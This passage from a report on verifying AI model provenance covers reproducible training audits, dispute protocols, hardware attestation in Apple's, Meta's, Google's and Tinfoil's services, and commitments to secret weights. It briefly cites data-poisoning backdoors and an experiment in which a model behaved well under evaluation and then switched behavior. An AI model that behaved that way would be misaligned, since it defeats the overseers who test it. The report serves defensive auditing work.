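Gensyn's answer is to divide the steps among many volunteers. This rules out tampering only if the volunteers cover every step. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that many would fit into one of Open-1B's steps. A backdoor planted in a single step might not survive the rest of training, but an auditor shouldn't rely on that.

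The software library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is proprietary. Auditors who distrust Gensyn would want an independent implementation, for the same reason that Wheeler's test of a compiler needs a second compiler. The audit also covers only pretraining, so a company that turned Open-1B into an assistant would have to make the later training repeatable too.

### Disputes and spot checks

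An auditor can avoid replaying the whole run if two parties have already done the training. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement between them. For a run of 80,000 steps, it could go like this:

1. Each trainer sends the referee 20 digests of its saved state, one for every 4,000 steps.
2. The referee finds the first digest that differs. Both trainers repeat those 4,000 steps and send a digest for every 200.
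3. They repeat the disputed 200 steps in the same way, then the disputed 10, until they reach the first step on which they disagree.
4. For that step, each trainer sends digests of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication.
5. The referee finds the first operation that differs, recomputes it if necessary, and rejects the trainer who got it wrong.

The trainers repeat only about 5% of the run. The method works if at least one of them is honest, but if both submit the same false result, no dispute arises. It also requires exact arithmetic. On an A100 GPU, this made training a 1B Llama model take 67% longer and fine-tuning an 8B one take 126% longer, in addition to the compute needed for the second run. Arun and colleagues' version ran on only one GPU at a time. Open-1B uses a later version of the same library, extended to run on a cluster.

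Arun and colleagues also discuss an alternative by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), which does the arithmetic at higher precision and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. This method slowed GPT-2 training by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 but produced 18 MB of records per step, which would add up to about 1.5 TB over a run as long as Open-1B's.

Other methods check only part of the training to save money. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's machine signs a record of every update, with digests of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights, and a random 1% of the updates are replayed. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The method caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier poisoning attacks needed, though a single bad update would usually escape replay.

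The signing program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, which they call an engineering assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for researchers comparing results on a leaderboard, but it is much less reassuring if the suspect is a large AI company with skilled engineers and a strong motive.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a company that pays someone else to fine-tune its model, and it lets the trainer use ordinary, inexact arithmetic. Checkers replay random stretches of the training and test whether the gradients, the calculated directions in which to change the weights, match within a tolerance based on honest runs on different GPUs. The system added 14.3% to the total computation and rejected at most 1.1% of honest work. In tests, it caught every shortcut, and an attacker who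 stayed within the tolerance couldn't produce the intended change in the model. But OVIG doesn't aim to catch every deviation, and the word-changing attack on quantized files is a reason to be cautious about any tolerance that nobody has tested against a determined attacker.

| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61B | Training 5–7 times slower, plus the audit | Auditors must cover every step |
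| Dispute between trainers (Arun and colleagues) | 1B trained, 8B fine-tuned | 67–126% on large GPUs, plus a second run | Fails if all trainers collude |
| Signed record with 1% replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2B | Up to 19% more time | Trainer might defeat the signing program |
| Replay within a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | A Qwen3 model, fine-tuned | 14.3% more computation | Small deviations can pass |

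### When the training data is secret

Anyone who replays a training step needs the data for that step. AI companies usually keep their data secret, and some of it may be private or licensed on terms that forbid sharing. Su and colleagues, for example, do not protect the privacy of data that checkers use in a dispute.

In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step on committed data and combine the results into one certificate for the run. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it may change only a small adapter.

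Proving a full training run is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require 2.3 years, and each of Open-1B's steps involves much more work.

Liang and colleagues therefore have the company commit to its finished weights before the auditor chooses test questions. The company then proves what score those weights get. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This lets an auditor learn how a secret model performs, but not what the company trained it on.

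For now, the company behind Larch could ask a trusted auditor to replay its final fine-tuning under a confidentiality agreement. This costs much less than replaying pretraining, and late fine-tuning is a convenient place to insert a hidden loyalty. The company should also record digests of its data and saved weights throughout training. If it waits until somebody asks, the auditor can't be sure the records are genuine.

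### Weights have no readable source

Even if compute were no obstacle, replaying training would prove less than rebuilding a program does. When a program matches its source code, reviewers can check the source for anything malicious. For example, the script that activated the xz backdoor was in the release archive, and anyone who opened the right file could have read it.

A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training code and data, and a planted behavior may not appear explicitly in either. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents. A person reading one every minute, nonstop, would take more than 600 years to finish. An AI model could read them much faster, but it would have to recognize which documents would teach Open-1B something harmful, and some of those might look harmless on their own.

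Aguirre and Millet argue that nobody can verify a model's billions of parameters the way they would verify software code, and that a developer can easily hide malicious behavior in them. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and switch to unwanted behavior later.

An auditor can be certain which documents went into the model, but still has to find out what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

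Knowing which documents a model was trained on is useful once somebody notices a problem. Suppose users discover that Larch quietly favors one company's products. If auditors have replayed the whole run, investigators know that the cause is in the recorded data, code or starting weights, and they can retrain without suspicious documents to see whether the bias disappears. Without a replay, they can't rule out data that the company never disclosed.

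## Tie the running server to the logged release

Suppose auditors have replayed Larch's training, rebuilt its engine and found every digest in the log. A customer of the hosting firm still can't tell whether the server answering their questions has loaded any of those files. The firm could log the full model and run a smaller one, and the inclusion proof for the full model would still verify. Asking the server for the digest of its weights doesn't help, because dishonest software can return whatever digest the customer expects. The customer needs evidence from a part of the machine that the firm can't easily control.

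Remote attestation gets this evidence from the processor. Apple, Meta and Google have each built an AI service around it since 2024, mainly to convince users that nobody else can read their data. It can also identify the model, but only if the designers include the weights in what the hardware checks. The companies' public descriptions are much clearer about software than about weights.

### How remote attestation works

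Larch's hosting firm would run the model in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, so the firm's staff and the other software on the computer can't read or alter it. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes such a setup at a small company that serves open-weight models. For Larch it would work like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the startup settings. Engineers call this measured boot, and the result is the machine's measurement.
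2. The machine creates a key pair. The private key never leaves its encrypted memory.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the new public key. It signs with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The customer's software, the client, checks the signature against the chip maker's root certificate. It then compares the measurement with the one in the public log.
5. If they match, the client encrypts the customer's question to the public key in the report, so only the attested machine can read it.

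The measurement is often a running hash, in which each new component $c_i$ changes the value left by the earlier ones:

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big)$$

A malicious component that loads late can't hide by restoring the honest value, because it would have to break the hash function.

Encrypting customers' questions to the attested key stops the firm from producing reports on a machine that runs the logged release while answering the questions on a different one. Many designs also have the client send a random number for the processor to include in the report, so that the firm can't reuse an old report.

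The hardware measures what is present at launch. If a program later downloaded and ran new code, the launch measurement would stay the same. Designers therefore also have to lock down the machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends an image that contains only the inference server and a few supporting programs, with remote login disabled.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. For example, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that summarizing an email uses PCC but proofreading a text doesn't. The original servers, called nodes, have Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of its operating system.

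In its *Private Cloud Compute* design post, Apple commits to recording the measurements of all code on the nodes in an append-only log. It also promises to publish the binary image of every production build, including the operating system and applications, along with the source code of some security-critical parts.

When a user makes a request, a load balancer sends the user's device a short list of nodes. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and gives the key to the request only to nodes whose measurements match a release in the log, so a node running unlisted software can't read the request. The request doesn't identify the user to the load balancer, and a relay operated by another company hides the user's internet address. Together, these protections make it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised node.

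The match would mean little if a node could load other programs afterward. Apple prevents this with a signed list of permitted code. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the node is running. The nodes also have no remote shell, so staff can't log in and change things during an outage.

Apple publishes each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant software update comes out. Devices may therefore send data to a release that no outsider has inspected. So Apple could deploy a malicious release, but it would have to leave a permanent record in the log, and researchers would notice if the matching software never appeared.

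Researchers can do quite a lot with the published software. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a recent Mac and 16 GB of memory can use its Virtual Research Environment to:

- list the logged releases and check that the log is consistent
- download the binaries of a release
- start a release in a virtual machine, with minor changes to the kernel and boot process
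- modify and debug the software
- run demonstration models on it

Apple also pays up to $100,000 for discovering a way to run unattested code and $1 million for discovering the most serious remote attacks.

However, Dittmar and colleagues report that the builds aren't reproducible and that the binaries lack symbols, the names that make machine code easier to follow. They reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it does use the published protocol, with some deviations in how it handles access tokens. Apple's server source code includes a check of the signature on one kind of token, but when the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, the node still processed the request. This affects access control rather than the choice of model, but it shows that published source can contain a check that the running service apparently doesn't perform.

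In an outside audit of the hardware, EY (2026) examined how Apple prepares and certifies its nodes and concluded that the controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centers, which use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that devices there will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware and plans to give security researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, which would let them test more than a simulation. Apple was still phasing in these protections over the summer, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the service enforced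 at launch.

Even perfect enforcement shows only which software is running, not whether it behaves well. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed this by simulating Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to develop authenticated photographs. They built two servers and logged the measurements of both. One only processed photos, while the other also kept a record derived from each photo. Both passed the client's checks and returned identical files for 27 photos. Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of a photo almost perfectly from about 48 KB that the second server had kept.

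Their experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps such data, and they tested a small model of the system rather than PCC itself. The experiment also assumes that whoever controls the log has approved the dishonest program. Apple would have to publish that program's binary, and a researcher could find the extra code. The protection therefore depends on skilled people reading each release.

### Whether Apple's log covers the weights

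According to its design post, Apple protects the integrity of "all code and model assets" in the same way as the system files on its computers. This should stop an intruder from altering the weights on a node. But Apple decides which weights are genuine, so an outsider can learn little from this protection about whether Apple itself has replaced the model.

The promise to log measurements covers code, and the promise to publish images covers the operating system, applications and other executables, but neither mentions weights. According to the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded, Apple's later PCC Security Guide has a chapter on runtime settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a node's behavior between restarts. An outsider shouldn't assume that a match with a logged software release also identifies the weights.

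Researchers can't inspect Apple's production weights. Apple's research tools come with demonstration models, and Dittmar and colleagues describe the production models as not openly accessible, so they studied the production model by sending it questions from modified Macs. They ran benchmarks from December 2025 to early March 2026 and repeated some questions to see whether the answers changed. They didn't, so the researchers concluded that Apple was still using the same model, even though it had announced a new one in January. A logged digest of the weights would have shown directly whether the model had changed.

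### Binding the weights with a read-only disk

Weights are too large to measure conveniently at boot, and the engine usually reads them from disk after the machine has started. The solution is to measure two small things instead: a digest of the weights, and the program that will check the weights against it. Tinfoil (2026) does this with an open-source tool called Modelwrap. For Larch's 140 GB of weights, the steps would be:

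1. Download an exact version of the weights and pack them into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout.
2. Split the image into 4 KB blocks, about 34 million of them, and build a Merkle tree over the blocks.
3. Put the root in a configuration file, and put that file's digest in the kernel's startup settings. The processor measures these settings at boot, so a change to any weight would change the machine's measurement.
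4. When the engine reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the read fails and the engine never gets the data.

Android phones have protected their system files with dm-verity since 2013. The engine doesn't need any changes, because the kernel checks the files. dm-verity also catches changes made between verifying a file and loading it, which an ordinary signature check can miss.

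Each node of this tree holds 128 digests, so four levels are enough for Larch. The tree takes up little extra space:

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \cdots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

Tinfoil measured about the same. Packing Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but a host has to pack a model only once. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks. Replies are as fast as before, because after loading, the engine works from the copy in the GPU's memory.

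The kernel can't check that copy, so the GPU needs its own protection. On Tinfoil's servers, the protected machine checks an attestation from each NVIDIA GPU at startup and shuts down if the check fails.

Anyone can download the same public weights, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the attested one. The root covers a whole disk image, so it won't match the file digests in the publisher's manifest. Larch's hosting firm should therefore log the root and name the publisher's manifest as the parent entry. It should also put the system prompt, filters and sampling defaults in the measured configuration.

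A host could still send the question to a cheaper model. Tinfoil addresses this by running its router in a protected machine too. A fixed list in the router program links each model's name to a public code repository, and the router forwards requests only to servers whose measurements match that repository's latest release in Sigstore's log. Changing the list changes the router's measurement. Tinfoil could still publish a new release with different weights under the same name, but the log would record it. A customer who needs the audited version of Larch should check the root digest rather than rely on the name.

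### Meta's and Google's services

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the app checks a server's measurements against a log kept outside Meta and connects only if the code is listed. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps the log. The log's entries include the images of the protected machines and hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. A log like this would have recorded the May 2025 change to Grok's system prompt.

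Using an outside operator improves on Apple's arrangement because Meta can't show one user a false log without Cloudflare's help. Users still depend on a single company's honesty, and the security firm Trail of Bits listed this dependence among the 28 findings in its audit of the service. Independent witnesses would reduce it.

Several of the more serious findings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* concern gaps between a correct measurement and a trustworthy server:

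- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the machine images, which made the logged digests harder to review.
- The servers running the models didn't verify the GPUs' attestations, so a protected machine might have sent messages to an unprotected GPU.
- A malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, could insert hardware-description tables into a protected machine.

Trail of Bits' full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), adds that Meta stored models as pickle files. Loading a pickle file in Python can run code hidden in it, so an attacker who altered a weights file could take over a server whose software matched the log, unless the server verified the file first. Meta may have fixed these problems since the audit, but other designers could easily repeat them.

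Google does more of the checking itself in Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for phone features. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes the digests of its application binaries in a ledger before they handle any traffic. But a phone recognizes a genuine server by a Google public key built into the phone's software. Google's internal systems check the server's attestation before letting it use the matching private key, so the phone relies on Google to do that check correctly.

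Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing this system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reported 11 findings, none rated above medium. They concluded that a rogue employee would find it very hard to access user data, but Google as a whole could still expose it by authorizing a modified server. They considered this risk unavoidable because Google also designs the chips.

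At the time, only Google and auditors it allowed into its internal systems could verify the servers. Anderson and colleagues were also unsure whether the log covered some security-relevant configuration files. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. The 2025 design would make it hard for an insider to replace a model secretly, but it gave users little protection if Google itself decided to replace one.

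| Service | Log operator | Published | Weights covered? | What the client enforces | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Binaries of every production build, some source | Protected on the node, but not named in the promise to log code | Encrypts only to nodes with logged software | EY: hardware controls effective. Dittmar and colleagues: protocol in use, builds not reproducible |
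| Meta's Private Processing | Cloudflare | Digests of machine images and prompts | Not named among the logged items | Connects only to servers with logged software | Trail of Bits: 28 findings, several of high severity |
| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Google | Digests of application binaries | Not named among the logged items | Accepts servers that can use Google's key | Anderson and colleagues: 11 findings, none above medium |
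| Tinfoil | Sigstore | Source of security-critical parts | Yes, through the disk image's root | Sends data only after the measurement matches the log | None named in its technical documents |

Tinfoil covers the weights best, but its task is easier because its public models have no secret weights to protect and anyone can recompute the digest. It also appears to have had the least outside scrutiny of the four.

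### The Weight Custody Manifest

In a paper on running models in protected machines, Anthropic distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that provides the computers. Private Cloud Compute and its rivals mainly reassure the data's owner. The Weight Custody Manifest, proposed in September 2026, is for model owners who have to put their weights on someone else's servers.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine has passed a check:

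1. The machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the owner requires it, produce attestations that tie the challenge to the machine's measurement and a temporary key.
3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If the machine meets the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this machine can use it.

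Larch's company could use this to require the hosting firm to run an engine and chat template from the public log, because the firm couldn't decrypt the weights on a server with different software. But this wouldn't prove to a customer that Larch had answered their question, because the firm could send the question to another model on a separate machine. The customer's client would still have to check the server.

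OPAQUE, the company behind the proposal, says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration doesn't confirm this, because it runs the broker and the protected machine as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. Pogorelec notes that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine that will run the model. The proposal is still a developer preview, so a company with valuable weights should run that test before relying on it.

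### What users still have to trust

The chip's maker can defeat remote attestation, because the client accepts any report whose signature leads back to the maker's certificate. A dishonest maker could certify a key it holds outside any real chip, or build a chip that leaks data. Anderson and colleagues point out that encrypted computation could avoid this in theory but is many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models.

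This is a particular problem when the company under suspicion also designs the chip. Apple designs the chips in its original PCC nodes, and Google designs the ones that run Gemini. Attestation from these chips constrains individual employees and intruders much more than the company. Apple's use of Intel and NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centers helps where an attacker would have to defeat two vendors' protections at once. But as Husain and Nguyen observe, it also adds suppliers and firmware that users have to trust, and a flaw in a component that nothing else checks could be enough for an attack to succeed.

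Users also have to trust anyone with physical access to the servers, which always includes the hosting firm. Researchers have used such access to break this kind of hardware. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false reports that look the same as genuine ones. Apple photographs the components of each node at high resolution before sealing it, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when nodes arrive at the data center. Only a few nodes can read each request, so breaking into one node would expose a small share of the traffic. These precautions work well against thieves and spies, but a customer who suspects the operator itself would want an outside party to control access to the servers, or at least inspect them without warning.

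Finally, the scheme works only if the client checks the server. Apple writes both the software on the node and the software on the phone that checks the node. An update that disabled the check would defeat the scheme, and finding it could take the kind of reverse engineering that Dittmar and colleagues did. Web pages are riskier because a provider can send different checking code on every visit. The remedy is to treat the client as another release, with a logged digest and a reproducible build. Customers with a lot at stake should use a client written by someone other than the company they are checking.

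## Decide what to publish when the weights are secret

A customer with a good client can confirm that a server has loaded weights with a certain digest. If the weights are secret, though, nobody outside the company has a file to compare with that digest. Suppose Larch's company keeps the weights of its next model, Alder, secret and sells access through its own service. It can still sign a manifest for Alder and enter it in a public log, but there are good reasons to doubt how much this would achieve.

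### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The most obvious problem is that outsiders can't hash or inspect Alder's weights. A Go programmer who distrusts the public log can hash the package they downloaded, but Alder's users would have to accept a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters that the company could have made up. However, if just one trustworthy auditor hashes the weights and gets the logged value, everyone else can rely on the auditor instead of the company. Even before an audit, publishing the digest commits the company to a specific file that a court or regulator could later demand.

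Outsiders can't rebuild Alder either. This matters less than it seems, because hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training of a large open model, and weights have no readable source for a reviewer to check. Outsiders can still rebuild Alder's inference engine if the company publishes its source code. If the company serves a quantized copy, an auditor with access to the full-precision weights can repeat the quantization and compare the bytes.

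A more serious problem is that the company itself may be the adversary. Google's log of Android apps mainly protects against somebody who misuses Google's key, whereas Alder's company can log whatever it likes. Certificate Transparency copes with dishonest certificate authorities because website owners can recognize certificates they never requested. No outsider can recognize a false entry for Alder's weights, except perhaps an auditor who has tested them. Without such an auditor, the log contains only the company's own claims. These claims are still useful because an employee who knows that the servers ran something else can point to a specific false entry.

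Closed models also change often, and different users get different versions because of experiments and routing. Logging every combination of weights, system prompt and filter would be unwieldy, but a company can log each component separately. If it runs four sets of weights, five system prompts and three filters at once, it has 12 components to log instead of 60 combinations. Each reply can then carry the digests of the three components that produced it. A dishonest company could still log a biased system prompt among many harmless ones and use it only for journalists. Companies should therefore also log the rules that assign users to versions, and auditors should test the rare combinations.

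Finally, log entries may reveal commercial plans. Competitors who see an entry for unfamiliar weights can infer that a launch is near, and attackers who see a burst of filter changes can infer that the company has found a weakness. The company can hide the contents of an entry until launch, as explained below. To hide the timing too, it could add one entry at noon every day, whether or not it has anything new to log. Once a version is in service, there is much less reason for secrecy, so outsiders should at least see its name and which components have changed.

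### What a digest of secret weights still provides

To hide a component while committing to it, the company hashes it together with a secret random number:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the component, $r$ is a random number of fixed length, say 32 bytes, and $c$ is the commitment that goes into the log. To open the commitment later, the company reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone who has them can repeat the hash. The company can't substitute a different component without breaking the hash function.

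The random number $r$ is most useful for small components. A filter's threshold might have only 100 plausible values, so without $r$ a competitor could hash all 100 and see which one matches. Nobody could guess the weights this way, but a digest made without $r$ would help a thief prove to buyers that a stolen copy was genuine. The company should pick a new $r$ whenever a component changes, because opening a commitment reveals its $r$, and a competitor could then test guesses about any other component hidden with the same $r$. While a component stays the same, the company can repeat the old commitment to show outsiders that it hasn't changed.

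These commitments bind the company to one version at a time and show when it switches to another. They also let someone check later whether a file is the version logged on an earlier date. For example, in 2029 a court might order the company to hand over the version of Alder that gave a customer harmful advice in April 2027. The company could fine-tune a better-behaved model and hand that over instead, but the log lets the court's expert detect the substitution by hashing the file and comparing the result with the entry for April.

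This works only if the company cannot rewrite the log, which requires an outside operator and independent witnesses. Someone trustworthy must also have seen the weights file or have the power to demand it. The company must keep the file, because a digest of deleted weights is almost useless. A court or regulator should treat a lost file much as it would treat a mismatch. The court would also need evidence, from the server or the replies, that those weights were in use.

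### Who could vouch for the file

The cheapest option is for an auditor to countersign the digest of the weights they tested:

1. The company logs its commitments before the audit begins.
2. The auditor hashes the weights on the machine that will run the tests, and checks the result against the log.
3. The auditor tests that copy.
4. The auditor signs a statement giving the digest, the system prompt and filters used, the dates, and what access they had.
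5. The auditor logs the statement, and the company cites it when it releases the model.

Step 2 is essential because an auditor who can only send questions to the model can't hash it, and signing a digest supplied by the company would just repeat the company's claim. Secure hardware may solve this problem by hashing the weights and running the tests without showing the auditor the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, on arrangements that also let the auditor keep the tests secret.

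A countersignature is only as trustworthy as the auditor who signs it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which stake their reputations on their audits, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. The collapse gives auditors a reason to be honest, but it also shows that a famous firm can approve false accounts.

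In an escrow arrangement, a public body holds a copy of the weights and can inspect them later without the company's cooperation. The storage is affordable. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, so storing every weekly update for a year would take 104 TB. Security is a bigger problem, because the archive would be a valuable target for spies. The company could deposit an encrypted copy and split the key among several institutions, so that a thief would have to break into more than one. The public body must check the contents before accepting the deposit, ideally by decrypting and hashing the file on a secure machine, because the company could otherwise deposit random numbers instead of the weights.

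With delayed disclosure, the company promises to release the weights on a certain date or when some condition holds. After the release, anyone can hash the weights and run their own tests. This eventually gives outsiders the best evidence, but it may come years after any harm. The company might also break its promise, or discover that releasing the weights would be dangerous or expose private data the model memorized.

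The public can test a model without access to its weights. The company publishes a set of questions with the model's settings and exact replies, and anyone can ask the same questions again. If the service gives repeatable replies, a changed reply suggests a changed model. However, a company that knows the questions can recognize them and route them to the audited version. An auditor could make this harder by logging a commitment to a large set of secret questions and releasing a few each month.

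| Design | Whom or what outsiders rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Countersigned digest | An auditor with access to the weights | Doesn't cover later versions |
| Escrow | A public body's honesty and security | Creates another copy to steal |
| Delayed disclosure | The company's promise | Evidence may arrive too late |
| Replayable tests | Repeatable replies | Company can recognize the questions |

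For Alder, a countersigned digest is probably the best place to start, since it adds little to the cost of an audit that gives the auditor access to the weights. Escrow makes more sense for versions that millions of people use, because somebody may need to investigate them long after the audit.

### The X release and Audrey Tang's proposal

In 2026 the social network X tried to be open about a system whose weights it kept secret. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk, who controls X, had promised to publish all its code and let outside reviewers confirm that the running system matched it. At that point X had not named any reviewers or described an audit process.

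On August 13 X published the code behind its "For You" feed in xAI's GitHub account. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, this made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. The release includes the coefficients that X uses to rank posts. A model called Phoenix predicts the probability $p_i$ that a particular user will react to a post in each of several ways, and X combines the predictions into a score:

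$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i\, p_i$$

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the coefficients $a_i$, including 0.5 for a like, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose that Phoenix gives these reactions probabilities of 10%, 0.5% and 0.01%. They contribute:

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.005 - 234 \times 0.0001 = 0.1266$$

Anyone can now repeat that sum, but the probabilities come from Phoenix, and X didn't release its production weights. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post by someone who read the code the next day, describes a demonstration model of about 3 GB and documentation saying that the production model is larger. X also left out the instructions for a language model that detects coordinated spam, noting that publishing them would make the system easier to game. The post points out that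 nobody outside X can confirm that the published code matches what X runs. The source is a personal blog, but this conclusion follows from what X withheld.

Researchers had raised the same problem before. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, John Thickstun of Cornell University criticized an earlier, "redacted" release for suggesting that outsiders could use it for auditing. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the August code before publication, but reading code early doesn't show what the servers run. X could have logged commitments to the production weights and the spam instructions without giving spammers anything useful. An auditor could then have checked those commitments against the live system.

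The company invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, argues that releasing the running weights alone could create a risk of fraud and still wouldn't establish which system the company had released. On August 28 Tang proposed three steps for AI models in general:

1. Include an identity hash in the name of every deployed version, and make its replies repeatable.
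2. Run the tests reported in the system card (the document in which a company describes a model's safety) inside secure hardware, and keep a permanent record of the full transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and the attestation.
3. Put an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be revealed under conditions fixed in advance, such as when public models already exceed it on every risk that people track.

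Before the reveal, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced particular replies.

The steps support one another. Until the reveal, a user can repeat a question only on the company's servers, so a company that consistently served a substitute would pass that test. After the reveal, anyone could run the released weights on questions that users had saved years earlier and see whether the replies matched. The prospect of that check might deter a company from cheating now. For this to work, users would need to save the settings and the version's hash along with each reply, and the company would need to reveal the system prompt and the engine as well as the weights.

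Tang's post doesn't name an institution to hold the escrow or decide when public models have caught up, and the company would have a strong interest in delaying that decision. The second step may also be difficult for the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* described confidential computing, as of May 2026, as typically unsuitable for running frontier models that take up several terabytes of memory. Tang says reproducible builds are the norm for proprietary operating systems and compares AI models unfavorably with them. This is too generous, since outsiders can't reproduce even the server software that Apple publishes for inspection. But Tang is right that users can't tell from a name such as "Model 4.5" whether today's model is the same as yesterday's.

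### Three months of Alder's log

Suppose Alder's log has an outside operator and independent witnesses, and contains these entries from March to May. The table gives the first four characters of each commitment.

| Entry | Date | Event | Weights | Prompt | Filters | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2 | Version 1.0 goes to the auditor | 7c1e | a40b | 51d2 | Company |
| 2 | March 24 | Auditor reports on version 1.0 | 7c1e | a40b | 51d2 | Auditor |
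| 3 | March 30 | Version 1.0 enters service | 7c1e | a40b | 51d2 | Company |
| 4 | April 14 | Update to 1.1 | 7c1e | d952 | 51d2 | Company |
| 5 | May 6 | Update to 1.2 | 3f88 | d952 | 51d2 | Company |
| 6 | May 19 | Emergency change, in service 40 minutes before this entry | 3f88 | d952 | e617 | Company |

An outsider can conclude that the company listed the same components for release as the auditor had tested, and can see how quickly the audit went out of date. Alder was in service for 63 days from March 30 to the end of May. For the first 15 of those days, the log lists the exact combination that the auditor tested, and for the first 37 it lists the audited weights. For the last 26 days, the company was serving weights that no outsider had signed for.

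An outsider can't tell how much version 1.2 differs from 1.0, because a commitment changes completely whether the company adjusted one weight or replaced the whole model. The new prompt could correct a spelling mistake or instruct the model to favor the company's products. An auditor with both versions could report how many weights had changed and repeat the earlier tests, which should take less work than a new audit.

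The emergency entry is harder to interpret, because the company may have blocked a dangerous request that attackers had discovered, or it may have loosened a filter that was annoying customers. The witnesses' signatures can show that the entry existed by a certain time, but the 40-minute delay is the company's own figure. A sensible rule would let a company change a filter first and log the change within an hour, as long as an auditor examined it within a week. There is much less reason to allow this for weights, because a company can usually return to the previous version in an emergency.

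The outsider also can't conclude that the company served only the listed versions. If a customer received a strange reply on April 10, investigators could use the log to identify which weights, prompt and filters to demand from the company, then run the same question on those files. If the files couldn't have produced the reply, that would suggest the customer had been using a different system.

### What the law requires

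California's main law on frontier AI doesn't require companies to identify the exact version they assessed. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All of these developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the report to include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but not a version number or digest. The larger companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

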